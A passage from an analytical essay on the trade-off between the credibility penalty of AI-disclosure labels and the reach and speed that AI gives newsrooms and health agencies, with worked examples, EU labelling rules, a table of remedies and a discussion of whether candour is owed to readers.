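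ChatGPT wrote each headline from the full text of a finished article, so the gain came from rewording a journalist's work. Compared with skilled writers' headlines, the gain could be close to nothing. Noels and colleagues cite a comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. A defender who already employs good writers would then need some other benefit from AI, such as speed or a larger audience.

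### When extra reach is worth the penalty

Suppose a health agency's vaccine notice reaches 10,000 people and 60% of them, or 6,000, believe it. The agency then uses AI to translate the notice into three more languages and reaches 12,000 people, but an AI label lowers belief to 57%. Now 6,840 people believe the notice, 840 more than before.

If *b* is the share who believe the unlabelled notice and *d* is the drop that the label causes, the audience has to grow by more than

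*d* / (*b* − *d*)

If disclosure lowers the share of readers who believe a notice from 60% to 57%, the notice must reach 5.3% more people (3/57) for the same number to believe it. A drop of 5 points requires 9.1% more people, and a drop of 10 points requires 20% more. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest gain in reach can offset a small penalty, as long as the new readers are as likely to believe the notice as the old ones.

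If the agency already reaches everyone, for example with an emergency alert to every phone, AI cannot add readers. The same label would reduce the number of people who believe the alert from 6,000 to 5,700 out of 10,000. AI might still help by getting the alert out sooner, and in a flood, an extra hour of warning could matter far more than having 300 more people believe it.

Wider reach can also fail to increase the total number of believers if the label lowers belief in the publisher's other work. For example, a newspaper might publish 100 stories a week, each with 1,000 readers of whom 60% believe it. It uses AI on ten stories, which raises their readership to 1,200 each, while the label lowers belief to 57%. Those ten stories gain 840 believers in total. If the labels also make readers one percentage point less likely to believe the other 90 stories, the newspaper loses 900 believers there,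 for a net loss of 60. Experiments have found only small and inconsistent effects on unlabelled items, but in this example a one-point drop is enough to outweigh the gain.

Mistakes are a bigger danger than labels. If the newspaper uses AI to publish 120 stories a week instead of 100, and careless checking raises the share of false stories from 1% to 5%, it publishes 15 more true stories and five more false ones. If a false story does more than three times as much harm as a true one does good, the extra output leaves readers worse off, whether or not the newspaper labels it.

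Chatbots that correct conspiracy beliefs reach only people who agree to talk to them. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade voters about as well as video advertisements per person reached, but that paying participants makes chatbots hard to scale. A health agency might therefore get the most from a chatbot by putting it on a page that worried people already visit.

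Defenders also face opponents who have no reason to disclose anything. Noels and colleagues describe work by Goldstein and colleagues in which propaganda written by GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, persuaded people nearly as well as human propaganda. If health agencies and newsrooms give up AI, they lose its speed while the people spreading falsehoods keep it. This is a reason to use AI where speed matters, such as in drafting corrections, though a faster correction may still not keep up with the rumour.

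### Remedies short of giving up AI

An editor who worries about the penalty can change how she uses AI or how she labels it.

| Remedy | What it avoids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI for research only | AI-written text | The time that AI drafting would save |
| Human review of AI drafts | Many factual mistakes, and the EU duty to label text | The reviewer's time |
| Labels only where content could deceive | The penalty on edited text and harmless pictures | Less information than many readers want |
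| A label that explains who did what | The assumption that AI did everything | Space, and readers who stop before the end |

Using AI behind the scenes is the simplest of these options. A reporter could have it transcribe the council meeting and search the minutes for mentions of the bridge, then write the story herself, so the EU's duty to label AI text would not apply. People who are told about such uses can still object. Trusting News found small losses of confidence when notices mentioned transcription or document analysis. Behind-the-scenes use avoids the penalty mostly because readers don't hear about it, and a newsroom that explains it on a policy page would reach only those who look.

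Human review does more for accuracy, although it limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a reporter spends an hour on the bridge story, with 40 minutes for finding and checking facts and 20 for writing. AI can save at most a third of that time, because the Commission's standard of review still requires somebody to check the facts. A publisher that claims much larger savings on such stories has probably cut the checking.

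Human review doesn't guarantee trust if the publisher also discloses the use of AI. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, mentioning human review did not prevent the loss of trust. Review may do more to protect readers' belief in a story than their opinion of its writer.

EU law already comes close to reserving labels for pictures and sound that could deceive. The Commission counts an invented but realistic picture of two footballers in front of a stadium as a deepfake, but not an AI cartoon of a historical event, routine colour correction, or an animation of retreating glaciers behind a television presenter. A newspaper could illustrate the bridge story with an AI-drawn map without having to label it or risking that readers take it for a photograph.

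Altay and Gilardi make a related recommendation, that platforms should label false AI content as false and not only as AI-generated. However, audiences want more labels than this. In Altay and Gilardi's 2024 experiment, participants favoured labels for most uses of AI, most strongly when it had written the whole article (5.77 on a seven-point scale). Labelling only content that could deceive may also lead people to treat every labelled item as a deception, including an honest reconstruction of a crime scene.

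Given these remedies, the claim that no measure short of abstaining from AI would work is the hardest of the five to defend for text. It is more plausible for cloned voices and realistic images, where publishers in the EU cannot avoid the label by editing. A health agency may do better to hire a real doctor to read its advice than to use a lifelike AI one.

### The reply that candour is owed

Some people would argue that a publisher owes readers the truth about how it made a story, whatever the effect on its credibility. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said when the code appeared that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. The credibility penalty strengthens this argument. If readers would judge a story differently after learning about the AI, a publisher that doesn't disclose it is withholding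 something that matters to them, and withholding it for that reason looks like manipulation.

An editor could argue that newspapers have never described every tool they use, and that she owes readers only a true story and someone to hold responsible for it. The EU's exemption for reviewed text roughly matches this position. But readers care who wrote a story, and they probably don't care whether spelling software was used, so the comparison with ordinary tools is only partly valid.

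To be candid, editors should also explain what AI did, even if a shorter notice would meet the legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, one purpose of disclosure is to help people "calibrate their trust". Although accurate, a bare "AI-generated" label on a story that a reporter researched and an editor checked does the reverse, because many readers wrongly conclude that no person was involved.

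If the editor accepts the duty to disclose, she can no longer count on the 0.23 points that ChatGPT's headlines gained without a label. With a label, they gained only 0.02 over human headlines, which is little reason to let AI write hers. Translation is a better case, since Trusting News found that disclosing it made almost no difference to trust. If AI lets the newspaper publish news of the bridge closure in Polish and Urdu, with a bilingual colleague checking each version, she can tell readers exactly how she did it and still inform drivers the English story would not have reached.
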